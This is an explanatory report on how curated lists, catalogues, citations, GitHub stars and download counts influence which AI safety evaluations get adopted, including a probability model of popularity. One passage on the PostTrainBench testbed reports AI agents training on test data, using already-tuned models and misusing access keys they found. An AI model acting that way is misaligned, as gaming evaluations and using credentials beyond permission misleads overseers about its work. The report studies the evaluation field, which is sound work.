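# How curated lists and individual endorsements steer which AI safety evaluations get adopted

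## What safety evaluations are and how adoption is counted

A safety evaluation is a procedure that tests an AI model for harmful behaviour, dangerous abilities or poor alignment, meaning that the model pursues something other than what its developers and users intend. Most of the models tested are large language models, systems such as ChatGPT that respond to text with text and increasingly operate software. The company that built a model may run the evaluation itself (first-party evaluation), or anyone else with access, such as a university or government institute, may run it (third-party evaluation). Researchers have published hundreds of these tests since 2018, but only a few appear repeatedly in papers and companies' reports.

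Test items are often very plain. HolisticBias, a 2022 test for social bias, contains the sentence template "I am an [attribute1] who is [attribute2]." *SafetyPrompts*, a review of open safety datasets (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), reports that HolisticBias combines 26 such templates with around 600 descriptive terms to produce about 460,000 test cases. An evaluator learns little from any single sentence, so the test checks whether the model handles thousands of near-identical sentences differently depending on the group they mention.

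A test also needs a scoring rule, and the choice of rule can change the result. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, gives the example of NESSiE, which uses paired cases. In one case the model must withhold forbidden information, and in the other it must provide information the user is allowed to have. A program searches the answers for keywords. NESSiE's strictest score gives credit only when the model gets both cases right, so a model that refuses everything earns nothing, although it would look perfectly safe if scored only on withholding information.

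A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, shared so that people can compare models. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues) uses a stricter definition, in which a dataset and a metric become a benchmark only once a community of researchers has taken them up. No benchmark could be unadopted under that definition, so the looser one is more useful for questions about adoption. Some counts are of datasets instead, and *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) defines a dataset as the bare set of inputs and outputs that exemplifies a task.

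A testbed is an environment in which a model acts while someone observes it. PostTrainBench, also in Solanke's catalogue, gives AI agents limited computing power to improve another model through further training. Its makers documented agents that trained on the test data, downloaded models that other people had already tuned, or misused access keys they had found. A list of questions would be unlikely to reveal this cheating, because it involved actions nobody had asked about. PostTrainBench also produces a score, so it counts as a benchmark as well as a testbed. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists 40 benchmarks, all published since April 2023, in which the model uses tools, executes code or interacts with an environment.

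Safety tests, unlike tests of ability, require someone to decide which harms count and how much. Any test of ability will rank GPT-5 above the much older GPT-2, but *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a safety test may rank it below, since GPT-5 could help design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. Two sensible teams can weigh harms differently, which affects how people choose among safety tests and is probably one reason there are so many.

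### More tests than anyone can try

Röttger and colleagues found 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. Only nine date from 2020 or earlier, while 43 came out in 2023 and 59 in 2024. The true number was certainly higher, because the review included only text datasets that anyone could download from GitHub or Hugging Face. These rules exclude testbeds that can't be written down as a list of prompts.

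Two counts from 2026 are larger. Solanke catalogues 195 safety benchmarks released since 2018, and Yu and colleagues reviewed 210. The collections overlap to an unknown degree, so the totals can't be added together. The counts also differ on the trend. In Solanke's data, new benchmarks peaked at 57 in 2023 and fell by 18% the next year, which he takes as a sign that the field is moving from producing tests to refining them. That conclusion seems premature, because his figures imply about 47 new benchmarks for 2024, while Röttger and colleagues had already found 59 counting only open text datasets. Cataloguers are also most likely to miss the newest tests.

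The tests belong to a much larger literature. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, put the number of papers on the safety of language models at nearly 50,000 in the two years after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, or close to 70 a day. Submissions in all fields to arXiv, a server where researchers post papers ahead of peer review, rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), who reports these figures in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, names AI writing and research tools as one of the causes. arXiv limited every author to two submissions a month from October, but that month's total still rose to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The artificial intelligence category has grown much faster than the server as a whole, with 闻乐 (2026) reporting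 a more than sixfold increase between 2024 and 2026 for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

Running a benchmark takes more work than reading about it. Chu and colleagues had two doctoral researchers try to run the published code of the safety benchmarks in their study, on a server with four high-end graphics processors. When the code ran at all, debugging and running it took about two hours on average. At that rate, one person would need 390 hours, or nearly ten working weeks, to run just the example scripts for Solanke's 195 benchmarks. If new tests kept appearing at the 2024 rate, there would be eleven more by then. Full runs can take far longer, since the datasets in the SafetyPrompts review range from 40 prompts to 21.5 million.

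So people choose a test without having tried it or read about most of the alternatives. Solanke says that users seldom study the methodological appendices and instead rely on a benchmark's reputation, the names of its metrics and its headline numbers. He doesn't measure this, but given the figures above, it would be surprising if they did otherwise.

### From being known to being used

Adoption means actual use of an evaluation by people other than its authors. It has several stages, with different people in control of each.

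1. Someone outside the team learns that the test exists. The authors' own publicity helps. So do the keepers of curated lists, which are selections of resources maintained by one person or a small group (on GitHub, often under the name "awesome list"), and people or bodies who give an endorsement, that is, a public recommendation under their own name. Even specialists miss a lot at this stage. Röttger and colleagues started in January 2024 with a list of 44 datasets, when by their own later count 85 had come out before that year began.
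2. Someone runs the test. The decision lies with individual researchers and engineers, within the limits of their computing budget and of the code and data that the authors released.
3. Later papers cite it. Their authors decide this, sometimes because a peer reviewer has asked for a comparison.
4. The test enters an evaluation library or a leaderboard. A library is software that bundles many evaluations so that each runs with one command; examples are the Evaluation Harness of the research group EleutherAI and Inspect, from the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their scores on chosen benchmarks. In both cases the maintainers choose what goes in.
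5. A developer reports a score. The company alone decides whether to do so, and where. The usual place is the system card, also called a model card, in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks at release. A few scores may also appear in the release announcement, the blog post or press release that presents the model to the public.
6. Someone relies on the result in a decision: to release a model, to buy it, to regulate it. Executives, customers and officials are in charge here. Reuel and colleagues cite Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which sets out when a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk, as one place where benchmarks have entered the law.

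A test can skip stages or take them in another order. An engineer may find it in a software library and never see the paper, and a company may use it internally for years without saying so publicly. The later stages also influence the first. People who consult a leaderboard learn which tests are on it, and some of them then run and cite those tests. The citations make the tests look like the obvious choice for the next leaderboard. This process, in which popular things become more popular, is called cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect, and it can help mediocre tests as well as good ones.

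### Citations, stars, downloads and reported scores

No central register records which tests people run. Chu and colleagues write that adoption "cannot be directly measured", so they use proxies, as does nearly everyone else who studies the question.

Their main measure of adoption is citation density, which is the number of citations a paper has received, excluding self-citations, divided by the number of days since its release. A paper with 300 citations has a density of 0.5 after 600 days, or 0.2 after 1,500 days. Dividing by days keeps older papers from scoring higher on age alone, but it doesn't fix the main weakness of citations, which is that people cite tests they have never run.

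Studies of other fields show how large the gap between citation and use can be. *Standing on Shoulders or Feet?* (2021) traced 1,169 citations to 81 papers that had presented datasets for research on software engineering. In 729 cases (62%), the citing study had not used the data. Even the remaining 440 overstate adoption, since they include studies by the same teams that had made the datasets. The share may be higher or lower for safety benchmarks. AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests popular in research on breaking models' safeguards, has more than 2,600 citations by Solanke's count, but that number doesn't show how many of the citing teams ran it.

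Surveys inflate citation counts further. *LAND* (2026) studied 423 datasets for neuromorphic computing (computing modelled on the brain) and found that most of the yearly citations came from large review papers, while the median paper cited a single dataset. One long survey can therefore raise the counts of dozens of datasets at once without anyone having used them.

Citations also miss real use. *The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers* (2019) reports a hand check of 500 papers from a medical-imaging conference. So many datasets were identified only by a web address or a name in the text that the researchers went back and recorded the form of every reference. For safety tests, citations can also miss the reuse of older items. Of the 59 datasets from 2024 in the SafetyPrompts review, 34 took some or all of their items from older datasets. A team that runs one of these newer tests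 may not know it is using older items, and will probably cite only the newer paper.

GitHub users can star a project to bookmark it or show appreciation, without having to install it. Among the benchmarks that Chu and colleagues studied, stars per day and citations per day had a rank correlation of 0.47 (1 would mean that both measures put the benchmarks in the same order, 0 that the two orders were unrelated). The benchmark papers collected significantly more stars than other papers on the same safety topics, but did not differ significantly in citations. Projects also keep their stars after maintenance stops, and Solanke classes the code repositories of 137 of the 195 benchmarks in his set as stale.

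GitHub stars can also be bought. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched GitHub's records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred one project and then went silent, or that starred the same projects together within short periods. It identified 6.0 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 projects with fake-star campaigns. Most of the stars promoted malware, but some went to AI projects. Sellers usually offer stars in batches of 50 or 100, which would matter much more to an obscure benchmark than to a famous project.

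Downloads are a closer measure of use, since a person who wants to run a test normally needs its files. But Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats* says that all files fetched from one internet address within five minutes count as a single download. Repeat visits after that count separately, and Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* warns that the figures are not deduplicated by user. An automated job that fetches a dataset every night can therefore add about 365 downloads a year, while a laboratory that saves one copy and runs it on fifty models adds one. Hugging Face changed its method in September 2024, so earlier and later figures are not comparable. Half of the datasets in the SafetyPrompts review were available only on GitHub and so have no Hugging Face figure.

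*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) notes that some data repositories count how often people have used a dataset in experiment runs. This count comes close to measuring adoption, but it can include only runs the repository has recorded. The paper also recommends giving each dataset a permanent identifier, so that researchers can cite the data separately from the article that introduced it.

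A reported score is the best public evidence that somebody ran a test, but it is weaker evidence that they ran the same test as everyone else. Only 39% of the benchmark papers that Chu and colleagues examined came with code that worked without changes. If two teams repair the same code in different ways, they may in effect run different tests and publish the scores under one name. Benchmarks also use the same label for different measures. Solanke found that "safety score" means strict protection of secrets in one benchmark and a weighted measure of medical safety in another.

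Unpublished scores are the larger gap. A developer can run a well-known test and leave the result out of the system card because it dislikes the result or doesn't need it. Many developers also test on private data. Röttger and colleagues found safety results for 16 model releases, 11 of which relied at least partly on undisclosed datasets. A test's absence from a system card is therefore poor evidence that the company never used it.

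## Why a few tests get most of the use

Citations and downloads are rough measures of use, but researchers who have counted use more directly agree that a few datasets get most of it. Their counts cover machine learning in general, and safety testing is a small part of that. Several of the counts rely on Papers With Code, a largely volunteer-built index of which papers reported results on which datasets.

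### How unequal the use is

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) ranked the datasets behind 3,765 language and vision benchmarks from the index by how many papers had used each one. The benchmark results ran from 2008 to mid-2021. The top 10% of language datasets had appeared in as many papers as the other 90% combined, and the top 5% of vision datasets had appeared in as many as the other 95%.

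Age explains some of this gap, since a dataset from 2010 has had longer to collect papers than one from 2020. When Ott and colleagues looked only at datasets whose first results dated from 2018, use was much less lopsided, though the top 22% in language and 21% in vision still accounted for half of it. Only 51% of all the benchmarks had results from three or more different dates. But they estimated that the index captured only about a third of record-setting results, so some tests that look abandoned probably had users it missed.

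Viswanathan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *DataFinder*, automatically matched 17,495 papers to datasets. A dataset counted only if the paper cited its source and named it at least twice in sections on experiments or results. Of the matches they checked by hand, 92.5% were right. In each of four fields (language, vision, robotics and general machine learning), more than half of the papers that used public data used at least one of the field's five most popular datasets. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, a set of recordings from a car driving around a German city. The 17,495 papers probably date from roughly 2012 to 2020, the years covered by a smaller set of 392 papers that the team labelled by hand.

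Whether concentration was rising is harder to establish. The main source is *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), in which Koch, Denton and colleagues followed 133 research tasks, such as face recognition, from 2015 to 2020. They measured how unequally datasets were used within each task with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is 0 when every dataset gets equal use and 1 when one dataset gets all of it. The coefficient is the average difference in use between pairs of datasets, divided by twice the average use. If one dataset has seven uses and three others have one each, the average difference is 3, the average use is 2.5, and the coefficient is 3/5, or 0.60.

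That was also the median for the 133 tasks in 2020. For comparison, South Africa, which had the most unequal incomes in the World Bank's figures at the time, scored 0.63. With task size and age held constant, the coefficient rose by an estimated 0.113 over the five years. The true inequality was greater, because Koch and colleagues left out datasets that only their makers had used. However, the rise was clearly weaker in language tasks, and it became a fall in some versions of the statistical model. Most safety benchmarks consist of text, so the general trend may not apply to them.

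Researchers also kept making new datasets while mostly using ones from other research communities. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets in use came from the task's own community, but datasets from elsewhere accounted for 57.8% of the use. Datasets introduced by just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

The supply of tests has since grown enormously. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) found 14,767 papers from January 2022 to August 2026 that introduced or updated an evaluation resource. Developers' own reports use a tiny fraction of these resources. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 416 candidate benchmarks from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. Of those models, 61 had scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 56 had scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert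 questions, though both test ability rather than safety.

Counts of evaluation runs look less concentrated at first. In *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which describes a community repository of results, the 25 most popular benchmarks account for about a quarter of some 230,000 runs. But six of them have almost identical totals, between 4,574 and 4,662, most likely because one leaderboard ran all six on the same models. If so, a few maintainers produced some 27,000 of those runs by deciding which benchmarks to bundle together.

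### How a small lead grows

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of the Matthew effect in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968). He relied mainly on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that famous scientists got too much credit and unknown ones too little. His best cases are discoveries that two people made independently, because their contributions are roughly equal and a difference in quality can't easily explain why the better-known person got the credit. Merton took the name from the Gospel of Matthew ("unto every one that hath shall be given"), and used the phrase "cumulative advantage" in the subtitle of a 1988 sequel, *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*.

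Besides describing the injustice to individuals, Merton proposed that a well-known name makes a contribution more visible, which is useful when nobody can read everything. According to figures he cites, an individual chemist read about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals. Someone choosing among hundreds of safety tests is in much the same position.

Recognition also brings resources. Merton observed that honoured scientists got better facilities, which helped them do more work worth honouring. Tests probably benefit in a similar way, because a popular one attracts people who fix its bugs and publish scores for comparison. After a few years it may be the better choice, even if it wasn't at the start.

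Merton described the Matthew effect among people, and his evidence was testimony. Koch and colleagues suggest that it also operates on benchmarks, but this is their interpretation of their counts, and they didn't test it. A proper test would require rerunning history several times to see whether the same benchmarks became the most used.

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers. Participants could play a song, rate it and then download it. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds", all starting from zero downloads, and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

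Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that saw no counts. The winners also varied, and a song's share of downloads differed more from one world to another than between random halves of the group without counts. The best songs, judged by their popularity in that group, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could have almost any result.

The team ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a grid in random order, then in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. Outcomes were more unequal and harder to predict in the second version. Salganik and colleagues describe the sorted column as a stronger social signal, but a song at the top may also get more plays just because people start there.

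A follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, showed 12,207 participants false download counts that reversed the true ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but this didn't hold for the market as a whole. So a mistaken signal can create lasting demand without fully erasing what people would otherwise have liked.

Popularity probably influences the choice of a safety test more than the choice of a song. The participants could hear a song in minutes before deciding, but trying out a safety benchmark takes much longer, so people have more reason to go by popularity. Researchers also benefit from using the same test as their colleagues because it lets them compare results, whereas the participants gained nothing by downloading what strangers had downloaded.

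### Two equally good tests

Chance alone can make one test much more widely used than another. Suppose two equally good tests, A and B, start with one use each, and each new user picks a test with probability equal to its share of past use. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, after the equivalent game of drawing a coloured ball from an urn and returning it with another of the same colour.

The first user picks A with probability 1/2. If that happens, A leads 2 to 1 and the second user picks it with probability 2/3. The chance that both users pick A is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. By symmetry, the chance that both pick B is also 1/3, so the chance that each test is picked once is 1/3.

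The same thing happens with any number of users. If *k* out of *n* users pick A, each order in which they could do so has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, and there are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such orders. Multiplying the two gives 1/(*n* + 1), which doesn't depend on *k*, so every possible split is equally likely. As users accumulate, A's long-run share becomes uniform between 0 and 1. A and B each have a 10% chance of ending with at least 90% of the use, so there is a 20% chance that one of two equally good tests gets almost all of it. If 100 users tossed coins instead, the chance of a 90–10 split would be effectively zero.

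Early choices matter much more than later ones. The test the first user picks has a 75% chance of holding the larger share in the long run. If a recommendation sends the first three users to A, its chance rises to 94%. If the same three users arrive when each test already has 50 uses, A's chance is only about 62%. A curator who writes about new tests could therefore have far more influence than one who writes about established ones, if people do choose roughly in proportion to past use.

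The urn also gives a baseline for the Gini coefficients above. If equally good tests start level, the expected long-run coefficient is 0.5 however many there are, using the same formula as in the example of four datasets. The median task in the study by Koch and colleagues had a coefficient of 0.60. Most of the inequality in a typical field could therefore arise without any difference in quality, although differences in quality could produce the same number.

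In reality, new tests keep appearing. Suppose that one use in ten goes to a new test and the other nine follow the urn's rule. In the long run, just over half of all tests have exactly one use, although the average is ten, and the top tenth get more than four-fifths of all uses. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that most values are small but a few are large enough to dominate the total. The average is therefore a poor guide to how many uses a typical new test will get.

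The urn model is wrong in one important respect, because its shares eventually settle for good, while real benchmarks lose their lead. According to *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), use of ImageNet, long the standard dataset of labelled photographs, peaked in 2022. Use of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose sharply from 2023. Its popularity was also brief, as Zhu and colleagues found GSM8K scores for only 10 of their 117 recent models.

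One reason is that models outgrow tests. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) started from 190 benchmarks named in 61 developer reports published between 2022 and 2025, and studied 60 widely used language benchmarks in detail. They called a benchmark saturated when the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models was small compared with the uncertainty in their scores. By this standard, 29 of the 60 were highly saturated. The share was 43% among benchmarks under two years old and 55% among those over five years old. This modest trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors in their fuller model. Each time a standard test becomes saturated, the candidates to replace it start with few users, so a few early adopters can have a large effect on which one becomes standard.

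### Better tests or shared tests

The simplest rival explanation is that popular tests are better. In the music experiment, participants who saw no download counts still preferred some songs to others. Small differences in quality can also produce large differences in use. If every laboratory has time for only one test of a given risk, and they all agree that one test is slightly better, they will all use that one.

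Datasets from 2018 provide some evidence for this. Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular ones with 20 that few papers had used. The popular datasets served a median of two kinds of task and contained a median of two separate benchmarks, compared with one of each for the others. They also came more often from people at a leading company or university. Launching a dataset as part of a competition made no clear difference. But the samples are small, and popularity may have led to the wider range of tasks, because the count included tasks the makers hadn't planned for, and researchers may well repurpose a dataset because it is already popular.

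Quality does not easily explain other cases. *SoK* (2024), a review of research on software for processing graphs (networks of linked items), found that by far the most popular test was running the PageRank algorithm on a 2010 snapshot of Twitter's follower network. The dataset's publishers had warned that its structure differs substantially from that of other social networks. Koch and colleagues found that only 7.5% of image-generation papers used data made for that purpose. Publishers had withdrawn two of the eight leading face-recognition datasets, one of them after serious ethical violations.

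A better explanation for much of the concentration is that a test becomes more useful when other people use it, because a score means little without other scores to compare it with. Koch and colleagues accept that some concentration is healthy, because a community has to work with a benchmark for a while to learn whether it measures anything. Some data is also so expensive or private that few institutions could produce an alternative.

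Studies of AI models for satellite images have so few tests in common that nobody can say which model is best. Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, audited 152 papers from 2019 to 2025 and found 401 benchmarks, most of which appeared in only one or two papers. The three most popular made up 10.6% of evaluations, and 35% of the papers with evaluations used none of the top ten. The Gini coefficient was still 0.51, so a middling value doesn't show that any test dominates. Even when papers used the same benchmark, their results could conflict. Two papers gave the same model scores of 30.1 and 62.2 on one benchmark, and Corley and colleagues attribute such disagreements to the lack of common software for running the tests.

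Relying too heavily on the same few tests also has drawbacks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) repeats an argument by Dehghani and colleagues that a dominant benchmark favours methods that happen to suit its quirks. People can also agree on a poor test as easily as on a good one. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes one way this happens: developers pick a benchmark because it is convenient, their model becomes famous, and the benchmark becomes a standard that nobody intended.

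Usage counts can't distinguish between these explanations. A researcher who copies others blindly and one who wants comparable results will both choose the popular test, and a good test will be popular anyway. Comparing research communities helps a little, because they are somewhat like the separate worlds in the music experiment. *SoK* found that 55% of the graph papers at OSDI, a conference on computer systems, used one snapshot of British web pages, far more than at any other conference. This looks like local custom, but OSDI's researchers may also have different needs. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) found that in research on systems that recommend products or films, the choice of dataset depended on both its overall popularity and what each research topic required.

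## Curated lists and catalogues

People can choose a test without trying the alternatives by copying colleagues or by using a curated list. On GitHub, such a list is usually a page of links under headings such as "privacy" or "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse). The maintainer can edit the page at any time. Anyone else can propose an addition by opening an issue (a public request on the project's page) or a pull request (a ready-made edit that the maintainer accepts or rejects).

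### Who gets onto a list

Some list maintainers invite authors to propose their own work. Zhenhong Zhou, who maintains *Awesome LLM-Safety* under the GitHub name ydyjya (2023), asks anyone who has finished "an insightful work" to open an issue and promises to add the paper quickly. People who have compiled all the papers from a conference can send a pull request. Under the heading "Advertisement", Zhou also offers authors who want more readers a promotional spot for up to a month, without naming a price.

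The five organisers of CryptoAILab's *Awesome-LM-SSP* have a more formal procedure. A proposer first checks a spreadsheet of the papers already on the list, then fills in a form with the paper's title, venue and links, the kind of risk and the kind of model. Neither this form nor ydyjya's invitation requires proposers to say whether a test works or whether anyone has used it. Getting a test listed may therefore depend more on its author's willingness to propose it than on its quality.

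Other lists are even less formal. *llm sp* grew out of the researcher Chawin Sitawarin's own reading. Sitawarin updates it "whenever my willpower reaches a certain threshold" and marks personal favourites with a symbol, but warns that the symbol doesn't measure quality. The company Corca AI publishes *Awesome LLM Security* (2023) without naming an individual maintainer.

| List | Keepers | How papers get in | Last known update | Coverage |
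|---|---|---|---|---|
| ydyjya | One named contact | Issue, or pull request for a conference collection | About August 2025 | Six topics; three benchmarks on the front page |
| CryptoAILab | Five named organisers | Form sent as an issue | After January 2025 | 2,352 papers: 1,183 on safety, 712 on privacy, 457 on security |
| corca-ai | Company account | Open contributions under written guidelines | March 2025 | About 60 papers, 39 of them on attacks |

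The lists cover some risks much more fully than others. The safety section of CryptoAILab's list has 530 papers on jailbreaks, compared with 116 on hallucination (fluent but false answers), 60 on fairness and eight on ethics. That list is the only one of the three in the table with a heading for alignment. Researchers who study attacks maintain several of these lists, so the proportions probably reflect their interests more than the size of the risks.

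Benchmarks can also be hard to find on a list. Corca-ai's page lists only four under its benchmark heading and puts Do-Not-Answer, a dataset for testing whether models refuse harmful requests, under "Black-box attack". CryptoAILab marks benchmarks with a badge instead of giving them a section, so finding a privacy test means scanning hundreds of privacy papers for the badge.

### Order, copying and neglect

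Where a test appears on a list probably matters more than whether it appears, since few readers will go through 2,352 papers. ydyjya keeps "classic or influential" papers on the front page and puts fuller collections in separate files. The front page includes three benchmarks: RealToxicityPrompts (2020), TruthfulQA (2021) and ToxiGen (2022).

All three were also among the five open safety datasets that developers reported most often when Röttger and colleagues checked 29 model releases in 2024. The list probably didn't cause this, because it began only in October 2023 and its maintainer was picking papers that were already influential. But beginners are the most likely to rely on the front page, which directs them to tests that are already popular. Röttger and colleagues consider two of the three, RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, unrealistic for current chat models, because they test how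 a model finishes a piece of text instead of how it answers a user.

List keepers also link to each other's lists. At least sixteen other lists link to corca-ai's and six link to ydyjya's, and five link to both. One of the five gives both lists five stars, and another repeats each keeper's description word for word. CryptoAILab names corca-ai's and Sitawarin's lists among its inspirations.

Given these links, list maintainers may have found the same test through one another, so its appearance on four lists is weaker evidence than four independent recommendations. The links don't show how often maintainers copy individual entries.

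Outsiders can't easily tell whether a maintainer has stopped updating a list. One index dates the last change to ydyjya's list to 24 January 2025, but it last checked the list only a week after that date, so it would have missed any later updates. SourcePulse's *Awesome-LLM-Safety*, an undated automatic summary, records a change four days before the summary was made and 1,508 stars, up from 1,137 in January 2025. The list was then gaining 165 stars every 90 days, which would date the summary to about August 2025.

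By June 2026 the list had about 1,900 stars, according to Context Awesome's *awesome llm safety*, about five times the 366 that Chu and colleagues recorded for JailbreakBench, a widely cited jailbreak benchmark. People may star lists simply to bookmark them, but some lists may still have a larger audience than the tests they include.

If a keeper stops updating a list, it stays online and other lists still link to it. It can't include tests published later, so it favours older ones for as long as people keep using it. AI agents may use curated lists too. Context Awesome offers ydyjya's list to agents through programs such as Claude and Cursor, but counts only 17 resources on it, so an agent that relied on that selection would miss most of what the keeper has collected.

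### How SafetyPrompts.com grew

Röttger and colleagues launched SafetyPrompts.com, the catalogue behind their review of safety datasets, in January 2024 with 44 datasets compiled from earlier work and their own knowledge of the field. They publicised the site on Twitter and Reddit, and researchers and practitioners suggested another 51. The team then searched the references in the papers for these 95 datasets, and for each new dataset they found, which added 49 more for a total of 144. Two authors reviewed each candidate.

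They decided against an ordinary keyword search because the obvious terms return thousands of papers on Google Scholar and still miss datasets about toxicity or bias whose authors never mention "safety".

Each of the three steps favours different tests. Specialists are likely to know their own and their colleagues' work best. The call for suggestions reached people who follow the field on social media, some of whom presumably proposed their own datasets. Reference lists lead to tests that other authors already cite, and rarely include the newest ones because few people have had time to cite them. All three steps could easily have missed a dataset with no publicity and no citations. Even so, 100 of the 144 datasets came from the second and third steps, so the catalogue would have been much less complete if its keeper had stopped after the first.

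The reviewers' personal knowledge may have influenced which datasets they included. Eleven of the datasets have an author at Bocconi University in Milan, compared with five for the University of Oxford. Three of the review's four authors work at Bocconi. The university may produce a lot of safety datasets, but the reviewers were also unlikely to miss any from there.

In *A Living Catalogue of Open Datasets for LLM Safety*, Röttger (2025) describes himself as the site's only maintainer. The site listed 149 datasets on 4 April 2025, five more than the review, which covered datasets up to mid-December. At the 2024 rate of publication, about 17 new datasets would have appeared in between. Publication may have slowed, but it seems more likely that Röttger, who maintains the site alone alongside other work, had fallen behind.

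The site groups datasets by purpose and lists the newest first. JailbreakBench, dated December 2024, was second among the 55 datasets in the "broad safety" group. But Röttger had added it in August 2024, and corca-ai dates the paper to March. The December date most likely comes from its publication at a conference. If so, conference publication can return a test to the top of the list months after its release.

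### Scores for quality

Röttger and colleagues did not judge the quality of datasets, mainly because a dataset's usefulness depends on what it is used for. They suggest BetterBench, a public database hosted by Stanford University, as a step towards agreed standards. It rates benchmarks from one to three stars and scores design and usability separately. Visitors can sort the table by score, filter it by tags such as "safety" or "agents", and open any row to read the reasons for its marks. SafetyPrompts.com is more useful for finding tests, and BetterBench for choosing between them.

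Simply comparing benchmarks' usability scores with how widely they are used can't show whether a high score brings more users. Good design might attract users by itself, or popularity might give the makers a reason to fix the code and write better instructions, which would raise the score. A better study would compare each benchmark's use before and after its score appeared, alongside similar benchmarks that had no score.

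Quality scores like BetterBench's may have only a weak effect on which benchmarks get adopted. Chu and colleagues found no significant relation between a benchmark's citations and the quality of its code, though they didn't test BetterBench's scores. A new benchmark, even a better one, would also lack the published results that a popular one already has.

### Twenty teams and one list

To estimate how much a shared list could narrow the choice of tests, suppose twenty teams each pick three of the 144 datasets in SafetyPrompts.com at random. The chance that one team leaves out a particular dataset is 141/144, so the chance that all twenty do is (141/144)²⁰, or about 0.66. Together, the teams would therefore use about 34% of the datasets, or roughly 50.

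If all twenty teams instead pick their three datasets from the same list of ten, together they will almost certainly use all ten, because the chance that every team leaves out a particular one is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. If only half the teams use the list and the rest pick at random from all 144, the expected number of datasets used is about 35.

Picking from a short list makes results easier to compare. Two teams that pick at random from 144 datasets have a 6% chance of sharing at least one, while two that pick from the list of ten have a 71% chance. Whether this is worth using about 40 fewer datasets depends on which ten are on the list. If they all test for the same kind of harm, all twenty teams will miss other kinds.

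Most real lists have far more than ten entries. A team that picks at random from a catalogue of all 144 tests is no more restricted than before, and it may learn about some it would not otherwise have found. Front pages, top positions and short selections for beginners are more likely to narrow a team's choices.

### Lists as research samples

To find out whether lists influence people in this way, a researcher would need to compare listed benchmarks with similar unlisted ones. Chu and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because every benchmark in their study was on a list.

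They had 31 safety benchmarks and wanted other safety papers to compare them with. A search for papers on hallucination alone returned about 37,100 results, most of which mentioned the subject only as background. So they took 382 papers from four GitHub lists instead, those of ydyjya, CryptoAILab, corca-ai and Sitawarin. They had found the benchmarks themselves through keyword searches, but when they checked, all 31 were on the lists too. (This presumably means the four lists taken together, since corca-ai's has no section on hallucination, the subject of 13 of the benchmarks.)

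All 31 benchmarks in the study were listed, so the data can't show how being listed affects a benchmark's citations. The lists may also include nearly every benchmark on the study's three topics, in which case being listed would hardly set a benchmark apart.

Chu and colleagues argue that any bias in the lists affects both groups equally, so their comparison still holds for well-known safety research. This is only partly convincing, because the benchmarks were found through a search, while the other papers had to be on a list. If list keepers accept almost every benchmark but only the better-known papers of other kinds, the comparison group is more select than the benchmarks. However, Chu and colleagues point out that benchmarks would look more influential beside average papers, so this bias would understate the benchmarks' relative influence.

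The subjects differ as well. Jailbreaks are the topic of 246 of the 382 listed papers (64%) but only 12 of the 31 benchmarks (39%). Part of the difference is probably real, since researchers can publish many attacks for every benchmark that measures them. Part of it may come from the keepers' interest in attacks, which carries over to any sample taken from their lists. Keepers and researchers also have professional ties. Yugeng Liu, one of CryptoAILab's organisers, has written a paper on jailbreaks with Chu.

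### Do developers follow the stars?

Experiments on GitHub stars provide some related evidence, because stars, like lists, let people rely on the judgement of others. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (Shen and Sood, 2026) describes an experiment on 622 new Python packages (bundles of reusable code) from the last week of April 2023. The researchers chose 100 at random and asked people they knew to star them. For 25 of those 100, also chosen at random, they bought another 50 stars each from an online shop.

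The median package had started with no stars. By 21 May, packages with stars from acquaintances only had a median 19 stars higher than the control group's, and those with both kinds had a median 69 higher. The added stars had no detectable effect on downloads a month after they arrived or at four later checks over the next four months. The starred projects didn't attract significantly more copies or contributions either.

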